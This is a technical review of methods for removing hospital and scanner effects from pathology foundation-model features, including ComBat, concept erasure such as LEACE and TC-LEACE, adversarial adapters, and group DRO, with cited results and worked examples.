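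The formula treats tiles as independent, but tiles from one slide share a patient and a staining run. A thousand of them provide much less information about the hospital than 1,000 independent tiles would, so ComBat will shrink its estimates too little. Setting *n* to the number of slides instead of the number of tiles would be safer.

Finally, ComBat removes the centre's effects and puts the biology back:

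$$y^*_{ijg} = \frac{y_{ijg} - \hat\alpha_g - x_{ij}\hat\beta_g - \gamma^*_{ig}}{\delta^*_{ig}} + \hat\alpha_g + x_{ij}\hat\beta_g$$

ComBat's formula includes the covariate *x*, which for new tiles may be what the task model is supposed to predict. If δ* is 1, the terms containing *x* cancel and only the subtraction of γ* remains. A user can therefore fit ComBat with tissue labels and apply only the shift to new tiles, but can't also correct the scale without knowing the tile's label or leaving out the covariate.

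*Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning* applied ComBat to deep-learning features from slides. After correction, patient characteristics associated with the source hospital, such as race and treatment response, became harder to predict. Microsatellite instability, a genetic property of some tumours, remained about as predictable in colon cancer slides from TCGA, with an AUROC of 0.667 before correction and 0.669 after (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking). This weakly suggests that ComBat left the biology in place, although a classifier that starts at 0.667 has little performance to lose. The test doesn't measure how ComBat would do at a new hospital, since ComBat can only correct slides from a hospital whose shift it has already estimated.

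### Concept erasure

Mean subtraction and ComBat apply a different correction to each hospital's features. Concept erasure applies the same transformation to the features of every tile, chosen so that a classifier can no longer predict the unwanted attribute. Most work on concept erasure comes from language processing, where the attribute is often gender, but the same mathematics applies when the attribute is the hospital.

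*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection. One first trains a linear classifier to predict the hospital from the features *f*. The classifier computes *Wf*, a set of weighted sums of the features, so it uses only the part of *f* that lies in the span of the rows of *W*. The rest of *f* lies in the null space of *W*, the set of vectors that *W* maps to zero. Projecting the features onto this null space makes the classifier useless. A new classifier can often still predict the hospital from other directions, so one trains another on the projected features, projects again, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing. The projections combine into a single matrix *P*, and the corrected features of a new tile are *Pf*.

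Ravfogel and colleagues tested this method on GloVe, a set of word vectors that clearly encode gender stereotypes. Before editing, a linear classifier perfectly separated words with male and female associations. After 35 rounds of editing, its accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still reached 85.0%, because the method removes only the information that linear classifiers can use.

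Repeated null-space projection also removes a lot of other information. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues obtained comparable protection against linear classifiers with one projection, along the line connecting the two group means. This single projection disturbed the similarities between other words less than null-space projection did over 35 rounds.

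*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. The method is designed to achieve linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the attribute can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. The paper proves that this holds exactly when all groups have the same mean feature vector. The intuition is that a linear function's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean. So if Utrecht and Nijmegen have the same mean, every linear score has the same average at both hospitals, and under a convex loss, variation around that average can only make the predictions worse.

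It follows that subtracting each centre's mean already achieves linear guardedness on the tiles used to compute the means. LEACE (short for least-squares concept erasure) does so without needing to know where each tile came from. Its formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

where *x* is a tile's feature vector and Σ<sub>XZ</sub> contains the covariance of every feature with every hospital label. *W* is no longer a classifier here but a whitening matrix, which rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. Reading from the right, LEACE subtracts the overall mean, whitens the result, keeps only the part that correlates with the hospital, undoes the whitening, and subtracts that part from the original features. Five hospitals have five means, which differ along at most four directions, so LEACE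 removes at most four of Phikon-v2's 1,024 dimensions.

Whitening is why LEACE changes the features so little. Suppose two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and only the first has a different mean at the two hospitals. An orthogonal projection would set the first feature to a constant, a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second feature, with both measured from their means. This is the best linear estimate of the first feature from information with the same mean at both hospitals, and the mean squared change is only 0.36. *LEACE* proves that no other transformation of this form (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant vector) achieves guardedness with a smaller mean squared change, even if some directions count more than others. The proof does not cover methods that use each tile's hospital label, such as subtracting centre means, which can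 change the features even less because it leaves all variation within a hospital alone.

In practice, LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than null-space projection. It erased 18 grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, from the internal features of the language model BERT by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of null-space projection removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the categories better than by always choosing the most common one.

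They also erased gender from BERT's features for short professional biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender only at chance level, while accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier correctly recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it was 0.158 after the developers refitted the classifier on the edited features. The refitted classifier's gap is more relevant to pathology, where users would normally train a new task model after correcting the features. It suggests that erasure may reduce reliance on shortcuts less than the chance-level gender prediction implies.

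The table shows what each of these methods would require for Phikon-v2 with five hospitals. A "vector" is a list of 1,024 numbers, and ComBat has one biological covariate.

| Method | Labels for fitting | What to store | What a new tile needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | Hospital | 6 vectors | Its hospital |
| ComBat | Hospital, ideally also biology | 12 vectors | Its hospital, and its biology if ComBat also corrects scale |
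| Null-space projection | Hospital | A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix | Nothing |
| LEACE | Hospital | 9 vectors | Nothing |

A correction that needs no hospital label can be applied to tiles from any hospital, but it may not work for hospitals it wasn't fitted on. LEACE fitted on Utrecht and Nijmegen removes the one direction that separates those two hospitals, and a third hospital's scanner may shift the features in another direction. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that guardedness is guaranteed only on the data used to fit the correction, so it may not hold even for new data from the original hospitals.

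### Learned transformations

The linear methods described so far can shift, stretch or flatten the features. An adapter, a small neural network placed after the frozen encoder, can also change them nonlinearly, which might remove traces of the hospital that linear methods miss. In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025) trained an adapter using gradient reversal, a technique for making features less informative about an attribute.

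The adapter turns the encoder's features into new ones, which go to two classifiers. One predicts the disease and the other predicts the hospital. Both classifiers learn in the usual way, by adjusting their weights to reduce their errors. The adapter also learns to reduce the disease classifier's errors, but the training procedure reverses the sign of the signal that reaches it from the hospital classifier. The adapter therefore changes in whatever way makes the hospital harder to predict. In effect it minimises

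$$L_{\text{disease}} - \lambda L_{\text{hospital}}$$

where each *L* is a classifier's loss and λ, which Zhang set to 0.5, controls how strongly the adapter works against the hospital classifier. After training, one discards the hospital classifier and keeps the adapter and the disease classifier. New tiles need no labels, but every training tile needs both a hospital and a disease label. The result is also tied to that disease. Features that an adapter has learned for one diagnosis may have lost what another diagnosis needs, so this approach is close to training a task model with a robustness loss.

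Zhang tested the adapter on 4,029 tiles showing two types of breast cancer. The tiles came from the four hospitals that contributed the most breast cancer slides to TCGA, so guessing the hospital at random would give roughly 25% accuracy.

| Encoder | Hospital accuracy, before → after | Disease accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 92% → 48% | 87% → 86% |
| Phikon | 85% → 45% | 85% → 88% |
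| UNI2-h | 79% → 19% | 92% → 92% |
| Virchow | 71% → 18% | 91% → 91% |

The adapter preserved the disease predictions but didn't clearly improve them. This is unsurprising because Zhang had balanced the diseases across hospitals, so a model could gain little by using the hospital as a shortcut. Zhang also split the training and test data by slide rather than by hospital, so the adapter had trained on data from all four hospitals.

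The drop in hospital accuracy is harder to interpret. The paper leaves unclear whether the later figures come from a newly trained classifier or from the one the adapter was trained against. The difference matters because, as Ravfogel and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work, a new classifier with the same architecture can often recover an attribute that seemed to have been removed. The below-chance accuracy for several encoders could mean that the adapter only made the original classifier fail, without removing the information about the hospital.

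An expanded version, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026), reports that the method maintains or improves disease classification and is especially effective outside the training domain. Another team, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), obtained worse results in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*. They used gradient reversal as a baseline for a different method and tested tumour classifiers on institutions absent from the training data. Gradient reversal generally lowered accuracy across the encoders they tried, while Macenko normalisation made little difference. Tuning may explain the worse results, since adversarial training is sensitive to its settings and people rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own method. Still, because the findings conflict, the benefit at new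 hospitals remains unproven.

*fmMAP* (Nguyen and Ho, 2026) uses supervised UMAP instead of training against the hospital. Ordinary UMAP links each tile to its nearest neighbours, then arranges all the tiles in a space with fewer dimensions, keeping linked tiles close together. The supervised version also uses class labels, so that tiles of the same tissue type are placed closer together and other differences count for less. Fitting it requires tissue labels but no hospital labels. To place a new tile, UMAP looks up its neighbours among the original training tiles, so users have to store those tiles' features as well as the fitted map.

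Nguyen and Ho report that fmMAP made the features of all eight foundation models they tested robust according to the robustness index, lowered the accuracy of hospital prediction, and raised average accuracy on tissue types above 96%. The index is a lenient test of fmMAP, because the method explicitly pulls tiles of the same class together, which raises the index. Testing on hospitals that contributed no tiles to the map would be stricter. The map places a tile from a new hospital according to its neighbours in the original features, so if the stain determines those neighbours, the tile may end up among the wrong tissue.

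*EXPOSE* (2026) edits individual components of the features. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each feature vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, with each number intended to correspond to something recognisable. A classifier then learns to use these numbers to tell two scanners apart, and the method sets the most informative ones to zero before a task model predicts whether a patient will relapse within five years. The classifier trains on matched images of the same tissue from both scanners. This prevents it from using differences in tissue to distinguish the scanners, but few hospitals have such pairs.

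### Replacing the features with a description

Zhang, Wu and colleagues' own method, GLMP, builds new features from a written description of the tissue instead of repairing the encoder's features. Virchow2 first groups similar tiles within a slide. Google's multimodal language model Gemini 2.5 Pro then describes each group, under instructions to cover cell shape and tissue structure and to ignore stain colour and brightness. A text encoder turns each description into numbers, and every tile receives an average of these, weighted by how closely it resembles each group. Virchow2's sensitivity to the hospital does little harm at the grouping stage, because all the tiles in a slide come from the same hospital.

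GLMP needs no hospital or tissue labels and no fitting to particular centres, so slides from a new hospital go through the same steps as any others. The table shows how accurately a linear probe identified the source institution in four collections.

| Features | Lymph node | Lung | Skin (Spain) | Skin (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| GLMP | 62% | 48% | 53% | 62% |
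| Virchow2 | 100% | 96% | 99% | 92% |
| Phikon-v2 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which hospital and tissue are completely linked in training and the link is reversed in the test. On the lymph-node slides from Utrecht and Nijmegen, GLMP's performance didn't fall. Without stain normalisation, the AUROC of classifiers built on ordinary encoders dropped almost to zero, meaning that they ranked nearly every normal tile as more likely to be tumour than the tumour tiles. GLMP's performance fell on lung slides, but it was the only method whose AUROC stayed above 0.5. It also had the best results at lung institutions left out of training, although some ordinary encoders were more accurate when training and test slides came from the same institutions.

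Much of this robustness appears to come from the instructions. When the researchers asked the language model to describe staining and colour as well, the features predicted the hospital much better. Tumour classification accuracy also depends on the quality of the descriptions. On the lymph-node task, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash reduced it from 91% to 74%. A description can only preserve what the language model puts into words, so GLMP may be least suitable for tasks such as predicting a mutation, where the relevant pattern may have no name.

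## When does correcting extracted features fail?

Subtracting a hospital's mean features misplaces its tumour tiles if the hospital has an unusually high or low share of tumours. Concept erasure can fail similarly. It removes whatever distinguishes the hospitals, which includes some information about cancer if one hospital supplies most of the cancers.

### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

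Suppose two sites supply equal numbers of tiles, and an encoder outputs two numbers per tile. Cancer adds 2 to the first number, and coming from site 1 adds 1 to the second, so biology and site occupy separate features. Cancer appears in 80% of the tiles at site 1 and 20% at site 0. The mean is therefore (1.6, 1) at site 1 and (0.4, 0) at site 0. These means differ by (1.2, 1), and the 1.2 comes entirely from the difference in cancer rates.

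Orthogonal mean-difference removal, a simplified eraser, deletes everything that lies along this direction. For a tile with features (*x*, *y*), only one number remains:

$$s = \frac{x - 1.2\,y}{\sqrt{1 + 1.2^2}} \approx 0.64\,x - 0.77\,y$$

| Value of *s* | Site 0 | Site 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | 0 | −0.77 |
| **Cancer** | 1.28 | 0.51 |
| **Site average** | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The site averages are now equal, so the eraser has achieved linear guardedness. But the gap between cancer and normal tissue has shrunk from 2 to 1.28, and tiles of the same class differ by 0.77 between sites. A cancer tile from site 1 is only 0.51 away from a normal tile from site 0, and such pairs make up 64% of all cancer-normal pairs.

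Before the edit, a task model could avoid depending on the site by using only the first number, but after the edit, any linear classifier that detects cancer also depends on the site.

LEACE's whitening step would change the numbers, but the site gap would still be 0.6 times the cancer gap, where 0.6 is the difference between the two sites' cancer rates. Subtracting each site's mean gives the same ratio. It preserves the full cancer gap of 2 but leaves a site gap of 1.2 within each class, larger than the original gap of 1.

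Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that null-space projection can damage task features even when separate features perfectly identify the unwanted concept. The method trains a classifier to predict the concept, then removes the direction the classifier uses. If task features help the classifier separate its hardest examples by a wider margin, it will give them some weight, and the projection will remove some of the task information.

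Experiments on text started with classifiers trained not to use the unwanted concept, so a good removal method should not have affected them. On a dataset of sentence pairs, however, repeated projection reduced task accuracy to chance whenever concept and task were correlated. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping the projection early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the unwanted cue was sentence length, the classifier had already become sensitive to length by the time its accuracy began to drop. These experiments kept the task classifier fixed while its features changed. Retraining the classifier could repair some of the damage but could not restore task information that the projection had deleted.

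### Two goals that conflict

The eraser in the example equalised the sites' overall averages, which He and colleagues call global guardedness. A pathologist would care more about equal averages within each class, so that cancers get the same average score at every site. A proof by He and colleagues shows that no edit can achieve both if cancer rates differ between sites and the features still carry a linear signal for cancer.

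The proof is short. Suppose a linear score averages *g*₁ for cancer and *g*₀ for normal tissue at both sites, so that it reveals nothing about the site within a class. If a share π of a site's tiles show cancer, the site's average score is *g*₀ + π(*g*₁ − *g*₀). The two sites' averages therefore differ by

$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(g_1 - g_0)$$

Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If the cancer rates π₁ and π₀ differ, *g*₁ must equal *g*₀, so the score does not separate cancer from normal tissue on average.

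The result assumes two classes and two sites, with every combination present in the data, but nothing about the encoder or the shape of the distributions. He and colleagues also prove a nonlinear version, so using a more powerful eraser does not remove the conflict. If the edited features are completely independent of the site, any score computed from them that is independent of the site within each class is also independent of the diagnosis.

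Equal cancer rates across sites remove the conflict, but they don't guarantee that LEACE will work within each class. A scanner may shift cancer tiles in one direction and normal tiles in another, and with two sites LEACE removes only one direction. In the simple example, though, balancing would be enough. If a user fitted LEACE on a subset with equal cancer rates, the site means would differ by (0, 1), and removing that direction would leave the cancer signal intact.

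He and colleagues also derive a formula that users can apply before editing anything to estimate how much global erasure will harm a linear task model. It assumes that scores follow normal distributions with equal spread and that erasure preserves accuracy within each site. For example, suppose the model's AUROC within each site is 0.92 and the cancer rates are again 80% and 20%. The formula predicts an AUROC of 0.79 over all pairs, but only 0.71 for pairs of a site 1 cancer tile and a site 0 normal tile.

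### Erasing within each class

He and colleagues propose an alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which aims to make the average features equal across sites within each class. It estimates the direction in which features vary with site, separately for cancer and normal tiles. It then removes both directions, using LEACE's whitening step to keep the change small. The same transformation applies to every tile, so a new tile needs neither a site label nor a diagnosis.

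In the two-site example, TC-LEACE would remove the second number and leave the first unchanged. The cancer gap would remain 2, and there would be no site gap within either class. A probe could still guess the site with 80% accuracy, because most cancer tiles come from site 1 and most normal tiles from site 0. This is harmless, since any feature that detects cancer perfectly would allow the same guess. Reducing a hospital probe's accuracy to chance is therefore the wrong goal when hospitals have different cancer rates.

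Fitting TC-LEACE, like fitting ComBat with tissue as a covariate, requires a site label and a task label for every tile. The edit is therefore specific to one task, and a laboratory with 95 tasks might need 95 versions of its features.

He and colleagues tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from one New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was whether a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition, was visible. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest. The table gives the AUROC of a linear classifier on features from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. In the last two rows, the comparison images show neither a pneumothorax nor a tube.

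| Detecting | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Pneumothorax without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

With unedited features, the classifier detected treated cases more easily than untreated ones, which is consistent with it using the tube as a shortcut. After LEACE, untreated cases were easier to detect, as expected from the two-site example. TC-LEACE recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost with LEACE. A small neural network lost much less, falling from 0.918 to 0.897 with LEACE and 0.903 with TC-LEACE, because it could use task information that was no longer available to the linear classifier.

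The last row matters most for robustness, because an untreated patient has no tube for the classifier to rely on. Unedited features gave the best result in that row, so neither edit made the classifier better at recognising pneumothorax without a tube. Edits might still help at a hospital where tubes and pneumothorax are less closely linked, but these X-rays can't show whether they would.

The second test used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "heavy makeup". He and colleagues formed 85 pairs, each with one attribute to predict and another to erase, and extracted features with four general-purpose encoders. LEACE's AUROC loss was concentrated in pairs whose attributes were strongly associated. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, TC-LEACE avoided about two-thirds of the loss that came from comparing images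 with different values of the erased attribute. It made almost no difference in the middle third and was very slightly worse in the lowest. Averaged over all pairs, its advantage did not pass the researchers' preset significance test. The loss estimate explained 92 to 96% of the variation between pairs in the loss from these comparisons.

He and colleagues were studying privacy. They imagine a hospital that shares features for detecting pneumothorax but wants to hide which patients have had a chest tube. For privacy, any successful prediction of the tube is a failure, but for robustness it matters only if the task model relies on the tube. The conflict between the two kinds of guardedness still applies to robustness, because it follows from the averages alone. The harm to linear task models applies too. An attacker's success at detecting the tube is weaker evidence, since it indicates only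 what a task model could learn to use.

### What nonlinear classifiers can recover

Linear guardedness does not prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering the erased attribute. After LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for that attribute on the CelebA data used for fitting, but a small neural network still reached 0.86 to 0.90 on new images, averaged over the pairs. On the chest X-rays, an attacker who knew the diagnosis detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.87 before erasure and 0.77 after either LEACE or TC-LEACE.

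Another correction, post-hoc orthogonalisation, made the tube easier to detect. It predicts the features from the attribute and subtracts the prediction. For a yes-or-no attribute, this means subtracting each group's mean. With the diagnosis known, a neural network's AUROC for the tube rose from 0.88 to 0.94 on RAD-DINO's features, and it also rose with the other two encoders. In the two-site example, mean subtraction widened the site gap within each class from 1 to 1.2, which may explain the rise.

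Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried to remove nonlinear dependence between features and an attribute. They measure dependence by looking for smooth functions of the features that correlate with functions of the attribute. If no such functions exist, the features and the attribute are independent. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks that gradually reduce this dependence while preserving other information.

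They tested Obliviator on language-model features, with gender or race as the attribute to erase. After the best earlier methods, the attribute could still be predicted with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above guessing, while Obliviator reduced this to about the level of guessing. On two datasets of tweets, it lost little task accuracy when it could use task labels, and more when it couldn't. Nonlinear erasure can therefore work, but as with TC-LEACE, the version that best preserves task accuracy can be used only when the task is known.

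Theoretical work also suggests limits. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper bound on how much other information can remain when erasure leaves no mutual information between the features and the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the nonlinear problem largely open and warns that nonlinear edits may damage unrelated information. *LEACE* notes that, in the worst case, features could contain an attribute in effectively encrypted form that no feasible computation could extract. That would matter little for robustness, because a task model could not extract it either.

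How much damage an eraser appears to do also depends on which other attributes a researcher checks. *MANCE* (2026) evaluates erasure on data with 40 attributes by measuring its effect on the five most correlated with the erased attribute and the five least correlated. The most correlated attributes are harder to preserve because they are partial proxies for what the eraser has to remove. An experiment that balances diseases across hospitals, as Zhang's test of gradient reversal did, is closer to the easier case of preserving weakly correlated attributes.

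### Guarantees stop at the fitting data

An eraser estimates the difference between hospitals from a sample, and the estimate is never exact. When He and colleagues applied TC-LEACE to new patients, a linear attacker detected tubes among patients without a pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC was 0.50 when they fitted TC-LEACE on the same features they released. For the test on new patients, TC-LEACE estimated a direction in 768 dimensions from fitting data that included only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax.

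They also give a rough formula for the error. If features have *d* dimensions and the eraser is fitted on *n* independent samples, a share *p* of them from one group, the squared distance that remains between the group means is about

$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

The distance is in standard deviations of the whitened features. For Phikon-v2's 1,024 dimensions and two equally represented hospitals, fitting the eraser on 10,000 independent tiles would leave a distance of about 0.64, and fitting it on 1,000 would leave about 2. As with ComBat, the number of slides may be a safer value for *n* than the number of tiles. However, a classifier has to find the remaining direction before it can use it, so these distances overstate the practical risk. The risk is greatest when the task model trains on tiles that were not used to fit the eraser, because the model can then learn the remaining difference.

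A larger sample does not help if it is skewed. Akbari and colleagues erased race from tweets while varying how strongly dialect was linked to sentiment in the data. In one version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. Their method lost more task accuracy for the same amount of erasure as the sample became more skewed.

### Site is decodable before pretraining

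It helps to know where a site signal comes from before correcting it. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, examined this with brain scans from 546 people at six sites. The study compared an encoder pretrained on brain scans, another pretrained on CT scans, and a copy of the same architecture with random weights. Rahbar then used linear probes to predict the site and scored them from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect.

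| Input to the probe | Site score |
|---|---|
| Encoder pretrained on brain scans, deepest layer | 0.95 |
| Encoder pretrained on CT scans, deepest layer | 0.93 |
| Untrained encoder, deepest layer | 0.96 |
| Scan shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, no encoder | 0.95 |

A scan of 1,728 voxels contains almost no anatomical detail, and it predicted sex with a score of only 0.33 on the same scale. Pretraining can't have created a signal already this strong in the raw image. The untrained encoder also matched or beat the pretrained ones on a second set of scans from six other sites, and two other untrained architectures predicted the site about as well. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features barely changed the site scores, so the recorded differences between patients don't explain them, though unrecorded ones such as head movement still could.

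Rahbar compared only two pretrained encoders, both with the same architecture, so other kinds of pretraining may still add site information. But given the controls, a linear probe that identifies the hospital from a pathology encoder's features with over 90% accuracy is not enough to show that pretraining taught the encoder to recognise hospitals. One would first have to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder and on the raw pixels. If the probe did equally well on these, cleaner pretraining data would be unlikely to help unless the training also rewarded discarding the site information.

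Rahbar also measured how removing the site signal affects performance on other tasks. Null-space projection reduced the site score in the deepest layer from 0.94 to 0.07. Balanced accuracy at predicting sex at new sites rose from 58.0% to 62.6%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Segmentation, the outlining of brain structures in the scan, became much worse. Removing the site directions from all five levels of the encoder reduced the overlap with the reference outlines from 0.84 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 0.83, so the directions that encode the site must also encode anatomy. The segmentation network had been trained on unedited features, and retraining it might have recovered some of the loss.

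### A decodable attribute may not be one the task model uses

Rahbar's segmentation experiment also gives evidence that the site signal can be harmless. Before any editing, a segmentation network trained on only two sites achieved an overlap of 0.84 at unseen sites, even though the encoder's features clearly identified the site. The reference outlines came from software designed to be robust to scanner differences, so the 0.84 does not measure agreement with human experts.

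Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined more systematically whether classifiers use the patient characteristics that can be decoded from features, in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They extracted features from 230,697 chest X-rays with six encoders and measured how well linear probes could predict 24 patient characteristics. They then removed each characteristic from the features with a linear correction, retrained classifiers for ten findings, such as pneumonia, and recorded the average loss in AUROC.

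| Characteristic | AUROC for predicting it | AUROC lost on findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to predict, but removing it made almost no difference. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding in the patient data mattered more, and explained about half of the variation in the loss. How well a probe could predict the characteristic explained less than 1% more. Removal was again only linear, and a neural network could still predict sex and race from the edited features with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91.

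These losses are an imperfect measure of whether a classifier used a characteristic. Kim and colleagues retrained their classifiers after each removal, so a loss near zero means that the retrained classifier could do without the characteristic, but the original may still have used it. A larger loss is also ambiguous, because removing one characteristic can damage another. For example, heart failure often causes fluid in the lungs, so an edit that removes heart failure may also remove some visible signs of that fluid. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this problem with their text classifiers, whose accuracy fell after the removal of a concept they had never used.

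Erasing an attribute also does not necessarily make a model equally accurate for different groups. Kim and colleagues found that the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUROC was 0.071 before they removed race from the features and 0.070 after. Erasing information about the hospital may likewise leave differences in accuracy between hospitals, for instance if one has more difficult cases.

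A more direct test of whether a model uses a cue is its accuracy on cases where the usual association fails. In the two-site example, these are cancers from site 0 and normal tissue from site 1. Kumar and colleagues compare a model's accuracy on such cases with the accuracy of a model trained without access to the association, for example on tiles from a single site. If the first model gets 60% right and the second 80%, the spuriousness score is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the two are equally accurate. The test requires enough of these cases to measure accuracy, and there are none if one hospital supplied only cancers and the other only normal tissue.

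## What does a robustness objective add when a task model is trained?

Developers can also leave the features unchanged and change what the task model learns from them. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so errors on rare cases add little to it. In the two-site example, where 80% of tiles at site 1 and 20% at site 0 show cancer, cancers from site 0 and normal tiles from site 1 together make up a fifth of the data. Suppose one classifier relies partly on the site and misclassifies 2% of the common cases and 30% of the rare ones, while another ignores the site and misclassifies 8% of every group. Their average error rates are 7.6% and 8%, so ordinary training favours the classifier that uses the site.

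### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. A group is a combination of a label and an irrelevant condition, such as "cancer from site 0". The objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the weights in training and *L<sub>g</sub>* is the average loss in group *g*. In the example, group DRO would prefer the second classifier, because its worst error rate is 8% and the first one's is 30%.

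The method gives each group a weight and adjusts the weights during training. At each step, it multiplies a group's weight by exp(η*L<sub>g</sub>), where L<sub>g</sub> is the group's loss and η sets the speed of adjustment, and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Groups with high losses therefore gain weight until the model improves on them.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. A laboratory usually knows which hospital supplied a slide, but it may not know which slides have pen marks. A large network can also memorise a small group, which brings the training loss on that group close to zero without improving its performance on new cases. Users therefore combine group DRO with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data.

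A model trained with a robustness objective can still be less accurate on one group than on average. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 74.5% for group DRO on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, compared with an average of 78.9%.

### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced a method that needs less compute. It trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces the last layer with a new one, fitted by logistic regression on a small dataset with equally many examples from each group. The rest of the network stays frozen, and only the small dataset needs group labels.

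One of their benchmarks, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The smallest of the four combinations of bird type and background has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The table shows worst-group accuracy on this and three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
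|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Last-layer retraining was about as good as group DRO on three of the four benchmarks. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points, because the new layer could no longer use a shortcut that works for most examples.

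Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that ordinary training already produces adequate features but that the last layer weights them badly. To test this, they trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared over its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on mixed backgrounds but 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the grey images, so the first network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well.

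Both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have recognised birds from the outset. However, the researchers obtained similar results without pretraining, using images with a handwritten digit in the top half and another picture in the bottom half. The label depended on the bottom picture, but the digit usually predicted the label too. A new last layer could generally identify the bottom picture from the features. The exception was a version in which the digit predicted the label perfectly and the network had to tell cars from trucks, which is much harder than reading the digit.

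These benchmarks differ from the usual pathology pipeline because the encoder was first trained on the task itself. Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues is closer to using an untouched encoder. On images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training an entire network on them raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with the fully trained network. Retraining the last layer can therefore change which features a model relies on, but here it did so much less than training the whole network.

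### Why balanced data helps

Later researchers found that retraining the last layer could improve worst-group accuracy even when the retraining data seemed as unbalanced as the original training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, which was that ordinary training gives all examples of a class nearly identical features and that fresh data avoids this.

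Group balance explained the results better. Retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training when both datasets had the same group balance, but large improvements when the second dataset was better balanced. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly, for example by equalising the classes.

Last-layer retraining is less of a separate technique for someone training a linear classifier on frozen features, because there is no earlier classifier to repair. The user can train on balanced data from the start, but still needs some examples of each combination of hospital and diagnosis.

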